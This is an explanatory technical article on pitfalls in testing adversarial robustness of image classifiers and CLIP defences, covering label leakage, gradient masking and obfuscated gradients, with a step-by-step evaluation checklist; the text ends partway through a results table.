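# Information leakage and masked gradients in tests of adversarial robustness, and how to check a defence with several attacks

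## What a robustness test measures and how it can mislead

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had recognised by changing the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers described this weakness in neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences. They test a defence by attacking it and counting the answers that stay correct.

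Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence are shown to be incorrect soon after they appear, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing robustness.

### The terms

An adversarial example is an input x′ that a model misclassifies because an attacker has slightly changed the original input x. The distance between the two, D(x, x′), must be at most a stated limit ε. Without this limit, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer.

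The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the tester must state which distance measure it uses, usually a norm. The ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so it permits large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. Digital images commonly store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value up or down by up to eight levels. Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.

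A high score cannot reflect real robustness if the budget, the most an attacker may change each pixel, is large enough. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which leaves a classifier no information to tell them apart. The earlier paper had used only one weak attack, which had not found the grey image.

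The budget is one part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, which may include the probability of every class or just the winning class. Carlini and colleagues hold that a test should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. They take this rule from cryptography, where designers keep the key secret and assume that everyone knows the algorithm. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a claim of robustness. If the makers of a defence claim robustness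 to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example that exceeds that limit may be interesting but does not refute their claim.

Two scores then summarise a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacks the tester ran.

### How the standard attacks work

The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

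> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for that label. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which training lowers. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate (+1 or −1), so the attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

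Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps do so much damage. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a step of ε in the worst direction at every input shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 shifts the output by about 96 times the average weight, although no single value moves more than eight levels. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but they are apparently close enough to linear for small steps to add up in the same way. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

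Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times and keeps the result within the budget:

> xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the size of one step. The projection Π brings any point outside the budget back within it. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they took seven steps of two levels each under a budget of eight. Without the projection, a pixel value could have moved fourteen levels. They started each run from a random point inside the budget. PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss, while FGSM relies on one linear approximation.

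Both formulas contain y because the attacker has to know which answer to move away from. In a test, y is the correct label from the dataset. This is harmless as long as nothing in the altered image reveals the label.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the attacks into a defence. While the model learns, the trainer keeps generating adversarial examples against its current state and trains it to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

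> min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. The inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the solution, and the protection can only be as good as that approximation.

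A weak attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the model considers least likely. At a budget of eight levels, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When the attacker took ten small steps towards the least likely class instead of one large one, the trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%.

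### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. A failed attack may mean that there was none to find or that the attack was too weak to find it, and the score is the same in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which a better attack can lower. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to show only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

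The bound falls in Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results. Every row is for the same adversarially trained network, and the attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Images classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network was just as robust in the last row as in the second. Three years later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. They measured 44.04%, compared with the reported figure of 47.04% that they listed for the model.

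The percentages in the table are out of all test images. Some researchers count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which would make the last row about 52% for the same network and attack. A reader comparing figures from two papers needs to know which count each paper used.

A failed attack can still be some evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the best that any attacker can do with gradients alone. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They presented this as a conjecture and allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own network, since later and better attacks lowered its measured robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. But their experiments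 used networks whose gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, so the results are no reason to trust a defence that masks its gradients.

The bound also holds only for the kind of attacker used in the test. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test-time defence for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. A test-time defence alters the input, the model's internal features or the model itself at the moment of prediction, and needs no retraining beforehand. The paper reports about 60% accuracy against ten-step PGD, averaged over twelve datasets, at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The attacker computes the altered image against the undefended classifier, before the defence acts, so the figure applies only to an attacker who does not know that the defence is there. Carlini and colleagues regard surviving such an attacker as a bare minimum,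 and not as evidence that the defence will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that, for a given set of inputs, no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. It sets a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas attacks can only reduce the upper limit. The two limits are occasionally close. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST model with a proven lower limit of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves the robustness of about 64 of 10,000 test digits unresolved. Proofs this tight are rare, and most published claims on harder image datasets rely on attacks alone.

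### Three faults that the word "leakage" can blur

A score can also mislead because information has ended up in the wrong place. "Leakage" can describe several such accidents, which need different remedies.

Label leakage happens when an attack computed from the correct label carries that label into the image, where the model or the defence can recover it. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained and tested on FGSM images classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones. They concluded that a one-step attack alters images so predictably that a network can learn to recognise the alteration. The remedy is to change how the attack uses the label.

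Gradient masking makes attacks that follow a model's gradients fail, even though adversarial examples still exist and the model's outputs can still be used to find them. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack using the usual loss but only 47.99% against an attack that used just the outputs. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's own design makes the gradients useless. The mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness also occurs outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes it in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. The defences changed the gradients, researchers kept using fixed attacks, and part of the apparent privacy disappeared under adapted attacks.

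The remaining fault concerns datasets and need not involve an attack. A robust feature is a pattern in the data that still predicts the label under attack. A non-robust feature also predicts the label, but a small change to the input can reverse the prediction. Researchers sometimes build a dataset meant to contain only non-robust features, to find out what a model can learn from them. Suppose they add a faint cat-like pattern to pictures of dogs and relabel them as cats, but some trace of a real cat's outline gets in too. A model trained on these pictures that then recognises real cats may have learned from the outline. This is called robust-feature leakage. The model's accuracy may be genuine, but it does not follow that the accuracy came from non-robust features.

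The literature does not always distinguish label leaking from gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues defined a leaked label strictly, as one where the model correctly classifies an image attacked with the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. Mądry and colleagues used the term more loosely, for a network that has overfitted to the narrow range of images FGSM produces and collapses under PGD. Carlini and colleagues describe weak adversarial training of this kind as a cause of gradient masking. A network can have both faults, so a tester who has fixed one should still look for the other. Masking can also affect claims about training data. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that training sets built to make models robust produced models with vanishing gradients, which withstood gradient attacks but failed against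 other attacks.

### The order of the checks

The checks below start with the ones the others depend on. Someone who runs ten attacks before checking the gradients may find that all ten fail for the same reason.

1. Establish what the score counts: which inputs, under which budget, and whether an image that the model got wrong before the attack can count as defended after it. This is also the place to look for label leakage.
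2. Find out whether the gradients are usable. If they are not, every result from FGSM or PGD is suspect.
3. Confirm that the attack itself works, with enough steps of a sensible size, and that it defeats a model without the defence.
4. Run several attacks that differ in kind, and count an input as defended only if all of them failed on it.
5. Build an attack for the particular defence, using everything that the threat model lets the attacker know.
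6. Only then take up claims about data, whether that a training set makes models robust or that it lacks certain cues. A claim that a training set confers robustness needs a sound robust accuracy to start from, and a claim about missing cues needs measurements of the dataset itself.

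## Check whether the defence reads the correct label from the attack

Every perturbation budget includes the unaltered image, so if a model already misclassifies that image, the attacker succeeds without changing anything. A model's true robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher than its clean accuracy. It also cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one permits. Published results sometimes break these two rules, and when they do, the attack has helped the model classify images correctly.

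Label leakage occurs when a defence reads the correct label from the attack. A network can learn to do this during training, and a defence that corrects images at test time can do it without any training. Attacking in many small steps stops the leak in trained networks but not in these test-time defences.

### Networks that learn the attack's pattern

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by comparing their FGSM-trained network with one they trained and tested on single steps towards the least likely class. This attack doesn't use the correct label. The budgets are in brightness levels.

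| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (uses the correct label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With a perturbation budget of eight levels, the FGSM network scored 12.1 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The test set held 50,000 images, so the attack turned at least 6,000 wrong answers into right ones. The other network lost about four points at the same budget.

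A simplified case shows how much of the label one step can leave behind. Take a linear model that sorts pictures of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, into two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive. FGSM has to push this total away from the correct label, so with ε = 0.1 it produces

> x′ = x − 0.1 · y · sign(w)

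Now add up the pixels again, but use only the sign of each weight:

> T(x) = Σᵢ sign(wᵢ) · xᵢ

The change at each pixel moves this sum by 0.1 in the same direction, so the attack moves T by 784 × 0.1 = 78.4. The direction depends only on the label, with T falling if the label is +1 and rising if it is −1. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the natural standard deviation of T is √784 × 0.3 = 8.4, so the attack shifts T by more than nine standard deviations.

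A defence could exploit this with a simple rule. If T usually has the same value for both classes, the defence can return the linear model's answer when T is within 40 of that value, +1 when T is below that range, and −1 when T is above it. Under FGSM this defence would be almost perfect, even on images that the linear model gets wrong. But it would be worthless, because an attacker who adds 0.1 · y · sign(w) instead of subtracting it moves T the other way, and the rule then returns the wrong label nearly every time.

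In real images, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so T varies more than it would if they were independent. Clipping the altered image to the valid brightness range also removes part of the change. But the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the spread of T for independent pixels grows only with the square root of that number, so large images can easily carry such a signal.

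Kurakin and colleagues reported that the effect vanished when they used an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps give more varied and less predictable results. In the linear model, however, the gradient has the same sign everywhere, so PGD ends at exactly the same point as FGSM and leaks the label in the same way. Extra steps remove the leak only if the gradient changes along the way, as it generally does in a deep network.

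They also advised testers to replace the correct label in the attack with the model's own most likely label, so that the altered image can reveal only the model's own prediction. This changes the results only for images that the model got wrong before the attack, which is where the impossible gains come from. When the model classifies the clean image correctly, its predicted label is the correct label, so FGSM produces the same altered image as before, and a one-step attack that was too weak on that image is still too weak. A step towards a random class or the least likely class is a different attack on every image, so it can also reveal that weakness.

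Some labels can also leak while accuracy falls in the normal way. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed these leaks because the attack caused many more errors than that. Under Kurakin and colleagues' strict definition, the count depends on which label-free attack is used for comparison. If that attack is simply stronger, some of the digits it breaks will look like leaks.

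### Rising scores when training never used the label

A defence may still read the correct label from the attack if the test uses that label, even when training did not. Kurakin and colleagues trained several networks for 90,000 steps, each on a different one-step attack, and tested most of them with FGSM. The network trained on steps towards the least likely class scored 72.9% with a budget of two levels and 76.2% with eight, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 76.3%. A larger budget should not have raised accuracy. Training on FGSM with the predicted label did not produce this pattern, but it gave little protection. Accuracy at eight levels was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended using random or least likely classes for training.

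Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw a stronger version of this on CIFAR-10. They too trained a network on steps towards the least likely class, so the training attack never used the correct label. They compared it with networks also trained on images from an iterative attack on an already defended network, a method they called cascade training. One of those networks had a penalty for representing an attacked image differently from its clean original.

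| Training | Clean | FGSM, 2 levels | FGSM, 16 levels | Iterated FGSM, 4 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step attack only | 92.3% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 33.4% |
| Cascade with the penalty | 91.5% | 82.4% | 69.1% | 42.5% |

The network with the best FGSM score was by far the worst under the iterated attack. Its 95.2% at sixteen levels overstates its robustness, since an attacker allowed sixteen levels needs only four to bring the network down to 9.2%.

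To explain the pattern, Na and colleagues compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at the same image after an FGSM step, averaging over 128 images. In a smaller network trained on one-step attacks, the two gradients became slightly negatively correlated at budgets between one and three levels. Beyond that point, going further in the original direction lowers the loss again, which weakens the attack. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

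The evidence partly supports label leakage. The FGSM images in the test were made using the correct label, so the network could have been reading it from them, and a score above clean accuracy suggests that it was. But the same network's accuracy against steps towards the least likely class also rose with the budget, from 88.3% at two levels to 90.7% at sixteen, and that attack doesn't use the correct label. A score that rises with the budget but stays below clean accuracy may therefore come from a gradient that reverses direction, a form of gradient masking that can occur without a leak.

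Some authors call both patterns label leaking. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) uses the term whenever accuracy is higher on larger perturbations than on smaller ones. By that definition, the least-likely-class result counts as a leak, even though the attack didn't use the correct label.

Vivek and colleagues also devised a test for networks trained on FGSM. They saved a copy of the network after every epoch, a full pass through the training data, and used each copy to generate FGSM images against the finished network. The finished network did well on images generated from itself but poorly on those from early copies. Those images were also generated using the correct label, so the network had evidently not learned to read the label from every FGSM pattern. They concluded that training had taught the network to generate weaker attacks and had not made it robust.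 They proposed reporting the lowest accuracy over all saved copies at each budget, which requires little more than disk space for the copies.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on PGD images is slow because every step needs its own gradient, so researchers have a strong incentive to train on one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues (2020) made this work much better by starting the single step from a random point inside the budget. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method can fail through catastrophic overfitting. For several epochs the network improves under both FGSM and PGD. Then, within a single epoch, its test accuracy under PGD collapses while its accuracy on the FGSM images in training keeps rising, so someone who watched only the FGSM score would think training was going well.

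Golgooni and colleagues trained networks with several methods for 30 epochs at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The methods included Wong and colleagues' method and GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020).

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random-start FGSM, step 1.25 ε | 84.3% | 45.1% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
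| Random-start FGSM, step 1.0 ε | not listed | not listed | 56.9% | 23.8% |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 51.9% | 24.5% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 26.8% |

The setting that did well on CIFAR-10 gave no robustness on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Shortening the step by a fifth prevented the collapse. A training recipe that has worked on one dataset therefore still needs a PGD test on a new one.

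Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that the gradient had begun to vary so much around each image that a single FGSM step no longer produced a strong attack. GradAlign penalises this variation, but according to Golgooni and colleagues it makes training two to three times slower than plain FGSM. Golgooni and colleagues looked instead at pixels whose gradient is close to zero. FGSM moves these pixels as far as the others, so a tiny change in the gradient can flip their sign and drastically alter the attack from one epoch to the next. The network's weights changed abruptly in the same epoch as the collapse. When Golgooni and colleagues left the 35% of pixel values with the smallest gradients out of the attack, the CIFAR-10 network reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD without GradAlign's extra training time.

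Li and colleagues (2020) saw robustness collapse briefly even in training runs that ended well, which suggests that a network's robustness can depend on when training stopped. Kim and colleagues (2020) noted that FGSM training always uses changes of the full permitted size, and that a network can become vulnerable to smaller ones. Repeating the FGSM test with half or a quarter of the step size would reveal this vulnerability.

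The cause is still in dispute. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training images on which a one-step attack lowered the loss it was meant to raise. A few of these images appeared before the collapse, and a penalty aimed at them prevented it. This looks like the same reversal that Na and colleagues measured eight years earlier. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features shared by several classes, which it had learned earlier in training.

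Papers from 2026 have proposed other causes of catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the weights, which would fit the abrupt change that Golgooni and colleagues recorded. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network has learned a fixed response to a hidden trigger pattern. If that is right, catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leakage, with the FGSM pattern as the trigger. A 2025 conference paper cited in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes to prevent the failure through "label information elimination".

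The two faults can still occur separately. Catastrophic overfitting causes a wide gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, though FGSM accuracy need not be higher than clean accuracy. A defence shows label leakage when an attack that uses the correct label does less damage than a comparable attack without it. The one-step network of Na and colleagues has the gap, and its FGSM accuracy is also higher than its clean accuracy. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, says that training with PGD avoids label leaking. That fits the networks described so far, but a test with PGD can also leak labels if the defence reverses the attack.

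### Corrections that reverse the attack

CLIP represents an image as a list of numbers, its feature, and chooses the class whose written description has the most similar feature. Two test-time defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, try to repair this feature after an attack. They make several copies of the incoming image, add random noise to each and average the copies' features. This average is the anchor. They then move the original feature towards the anchor, and usually past it:

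> corrected feature = g + α · (anchor − g)

Here g is the feature of the incoming image and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 1 the result is the anchor, and a larger α moves it past the anchor. AOM corrects every image, while Defend-CLIP corrects only those whose features react suspiciously to noise.

Malik and colleagues, who proposed ReACT-CLIP as a better defence of this kind, found that the usual way of testing such corrections inflates the score. Earlier papers attacked every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassified, and counted every correct answer afterwards. The defence may have protected the images that CLIP classified correctly before the attack, but the others had no correct answer to protect. Malik and colleagues use the term label leakage for a correct answer on an image that CLIP had originally misclassified.

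A little algebra shows how an attack can produce one. Let f be the feature of the clean image. The attack moves it away from the correct class, so write the attacked feature as f − v, where v points back towards that class. Suppose that the noise washes out the attack completely and the anchor equals f. Then

> corrected feature = (f − v) + α · v = f + (α − 1) · v

The correction returns the image to its starting point when α = 1, but α = 2.4 moves it past that point by 1.4 · v, closer to the correct class than the clean image was. The direction v exists only because the attacker used the correct label to compute the attack. A stronger attack makes v longer, so the corrected image ends up further past its starting point, towards the correct class.

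The experiments fit this explanation well. Malik and colleagues attacked over 140,000 images from twelve datasets with ten-step PGD and varied the strength of the correction, α. Undefended CLIP's accuracy on clean images averaged 66.5% across the datasets. With the correction, accuracy under attack exceeded 66.5% once α reached about 1.4 to 1.5.

| | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
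| "Robust" accuracy with α = 2.4, every image attacked | 73.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 85.3% |
| Points added by leakage at Defend-CLIP's published setting | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The figure was highest for the strongest attack, where the correction at its peak gave the right answer on about two thirds of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified. Those images were about a third of the total, so these corrections could add about 22 points to the score. Leakage was highest at intermediate noise strengths, because very weak noise barely moved the features and very strong noise drowned out the direction that the attack had left.

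The best evidence for this explanation comes from a control without an attack. Malik and colleagues passed the same misclassified images, unaltered, through Defend-CLIP's correction, and almost none were then classified correctly. When they attacked the images first, tens of thousands were. The correction therefore relies on the attack for information about the correct label, and can't repair CLIP's mistakes in general.

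The inflation at Defend-CLIP's published setting, α = 1.2, was much smaller than at the extreme settings. It shrank further at the two largest budgets because the fixed amount of noise was too weak to reverse those attacks. It was largest on datasets where CLIP already did badly. Under the stricter count, which does not attack images that CLIP already had wrong, Defend-CLIP scored 47.4% at 1/255 and 46.9% at 4/255, so leakage accounted for only a small part of its score. Leakage is a greater danger when choosing the settings, because someone who tunes α on the inflated score will always choose the largest value available.

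Malik and colleagues also rescored the runs, giving credit only for images that CLIP had recognised before the attack, and noted that no setting then exceeded 66.5%. This does not confirm anything about the mechanism, because no defence can score above 66.5% if only 66.5% of the images are eligible.

Their rule for choosing images is also incomplete, because it checks whether the undefended model classified them correctly, not whether AOM did. AOM's correction causes errors on many clean images, lowering accuracy from 66.5% to 50.6%. Under attack at 1/255, AOM scored 55.9% even by the stricter count, so the attack was still raising its accuracy, probably because the correction could reverse the attack's changes. Counting only images that AOM classified correctly before the attack would have limited the score to 50.6%.

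ReACT-CLIP has a milder problem. Against 100-step PGD on nine of the datasets, it scored 59.0% at 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues say a similar pattern under ten-step PGD arises because the detector misses some weak attacks and leaves those images uncorrected. That may well be the reason, but an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use a weak attack, so the score at 16/255 should be no higher than 59.0%.

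All four of Malik and colleagues' attacks, including AutoAttack, target CLIP without the defence, so even a correct count would provide no evidence about an attacker who knows the correction will follow.

### Running the check

1. Classify every clean test image with the complete defended system, and let an image count as defended only if the system gets it right both before and after the attack. If the defence uses random noise, repeat the clean run, since a borderline image may pass once by luck. State whether the score is out of all test images or only those that the system first got right.

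2. Record how many images went from wrong to right under attack. Accuracy above the clean figure is a clear alarm, but as the 79 MNIST digits show, a small leak can hide behind a larger number of new errors. Compare the scores across budgets as well. If a smaller budget gave a lower score, that lower score also applies to every larger budget.

3. Repeat the attack without the correct label. Use the model's predicted label on the images it got wrong: if they stop turning into correct answers, the label was the source. On images it got right the predicted label changes nothing, so aim those at a random class, and draw that class without looking at the correct one. For a network trained on one-step attacks, add a run with many small steps. A drop in that run alone could mean either leakage or catastrophic overfitting, and the label-free run helps to separate them.

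4. If the defence has a correction that works at test time, run it on the misclassified images with no attack. Random noise averaged over several copies will repair a few by chance, and this run gives the number to expect. A much larger number after the attack means that the attack supplied the answer.

5. Choose the defence's settings on validation images that play no part in the final score, and apply the same counting rule there. Malik and colleagues calibrated ReACT-CLIP's correction on Caltech256, which is also one of their twelve test datasets. They compared detection thresholds on the test results too: the row for the threshold they chose is identical to the headline figures. The thresholds they tried moved accuracy at 1/255 between 55.3% and 59.6%, so the choice probably did not create the reported advantage at large budgets, but it could decide a close comparison with another defence.

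## Check whether the gradients guide the attack

PGD depends on the gradient at every step. A masked gradient may be missing, random or misleading, so the attack wanders or stays where it started, and the test counts the image as defended.

### How rounding can erase a gradient

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the scores 10, 0 and −5, and the first class is correct. Researchers call these raw scores logits. The model turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives about 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.0000003. Attackers usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

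> ∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

Here z stands for a logit and p for a probability, y is the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes.

Multiplying all the logits by 11 gives 110, 0 and −55. If the model does this for every picture, its predictions and adversarial examples stay the same. But the second class's probability is now about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and single precision, a common 32-bit number format, has no positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds both wrong classes' probabilities to 0 and the correct class's to 1. Every term of the gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD can't move.

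An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. But part of the gradient can disappear much earlier. Just doubling the logits makes the correct class's probability round to 1, and the attack loses the term that would push that class's logit down.

The attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 model. At the original scale, almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to measure the model's robustness much more accurately. AutoAttack avoids the problem by using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

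Sometimes the logits need to be larger instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues examined GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images that PGD can make the model misclassify in few steps. They multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack and compared the results with the published figures for CIFAR-10.

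| Training method | 20-step PGD, as published | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training (milder examples) | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The scaling moved GAIRAT from the best of the three to the worst, but it weakened the attack on the other two. A tester should therefore try scaling factors above and below 1 and keep the lowest score for each model. More steps would not have exposed the fault, since 200 steps of PGD barely lowered GAIRAT's score.

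Scaling up the logits changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. When the probabilities are spread over many wrong classes, the gradient pushes towards all of them at once, and larger logits concentrate it on the most likely one. Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling gives the attack a stronger gradient, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their attack ignores the gradient's size.

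### Obfuscated gradients and their repairs

Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. They found all three among the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one entry, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when they added adversarial training.

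Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real defence to get the prediction, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the operation that has no useful gradient. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it, well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' model, which doesn't use the encoding.

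Many defences clean the image and return something close to the original. The stand-in can then be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

> ∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the cleaning operation and f is the classifier. The stand-in should be used only in the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used one in the forward calculation, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

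Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Xie and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels square to a random size below 331, then placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible arrangements, and a change that fools the classifier in one may fail in the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws:

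> ∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over all such transformations, and k is the number of draws at each step. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small fixed set of arrangements, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called a broader attack "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the altered picture fooled the classifier all ten times. Against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

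Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold.

Defense-GAN uses such a loop to search for the closest picture that a generative network can produce, and classifies that picture instead of the input. An attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterisation, which means searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged. These have the form x = h(z) with g(h(z)) = h(z), where g is the loop, so the attacker can compute the gradient of f(h(z)) instead. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among its outputs, which would defeat a perfect version of the defence every time.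 The real search is imperfect and doesn't return those digits exactly, so the researchers used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the digits.

The table gives their results for the nine defences they studied, each without any additional adversarial training that its designers proposed.

| Defence | Type of masking | Budget | Accuracy left |
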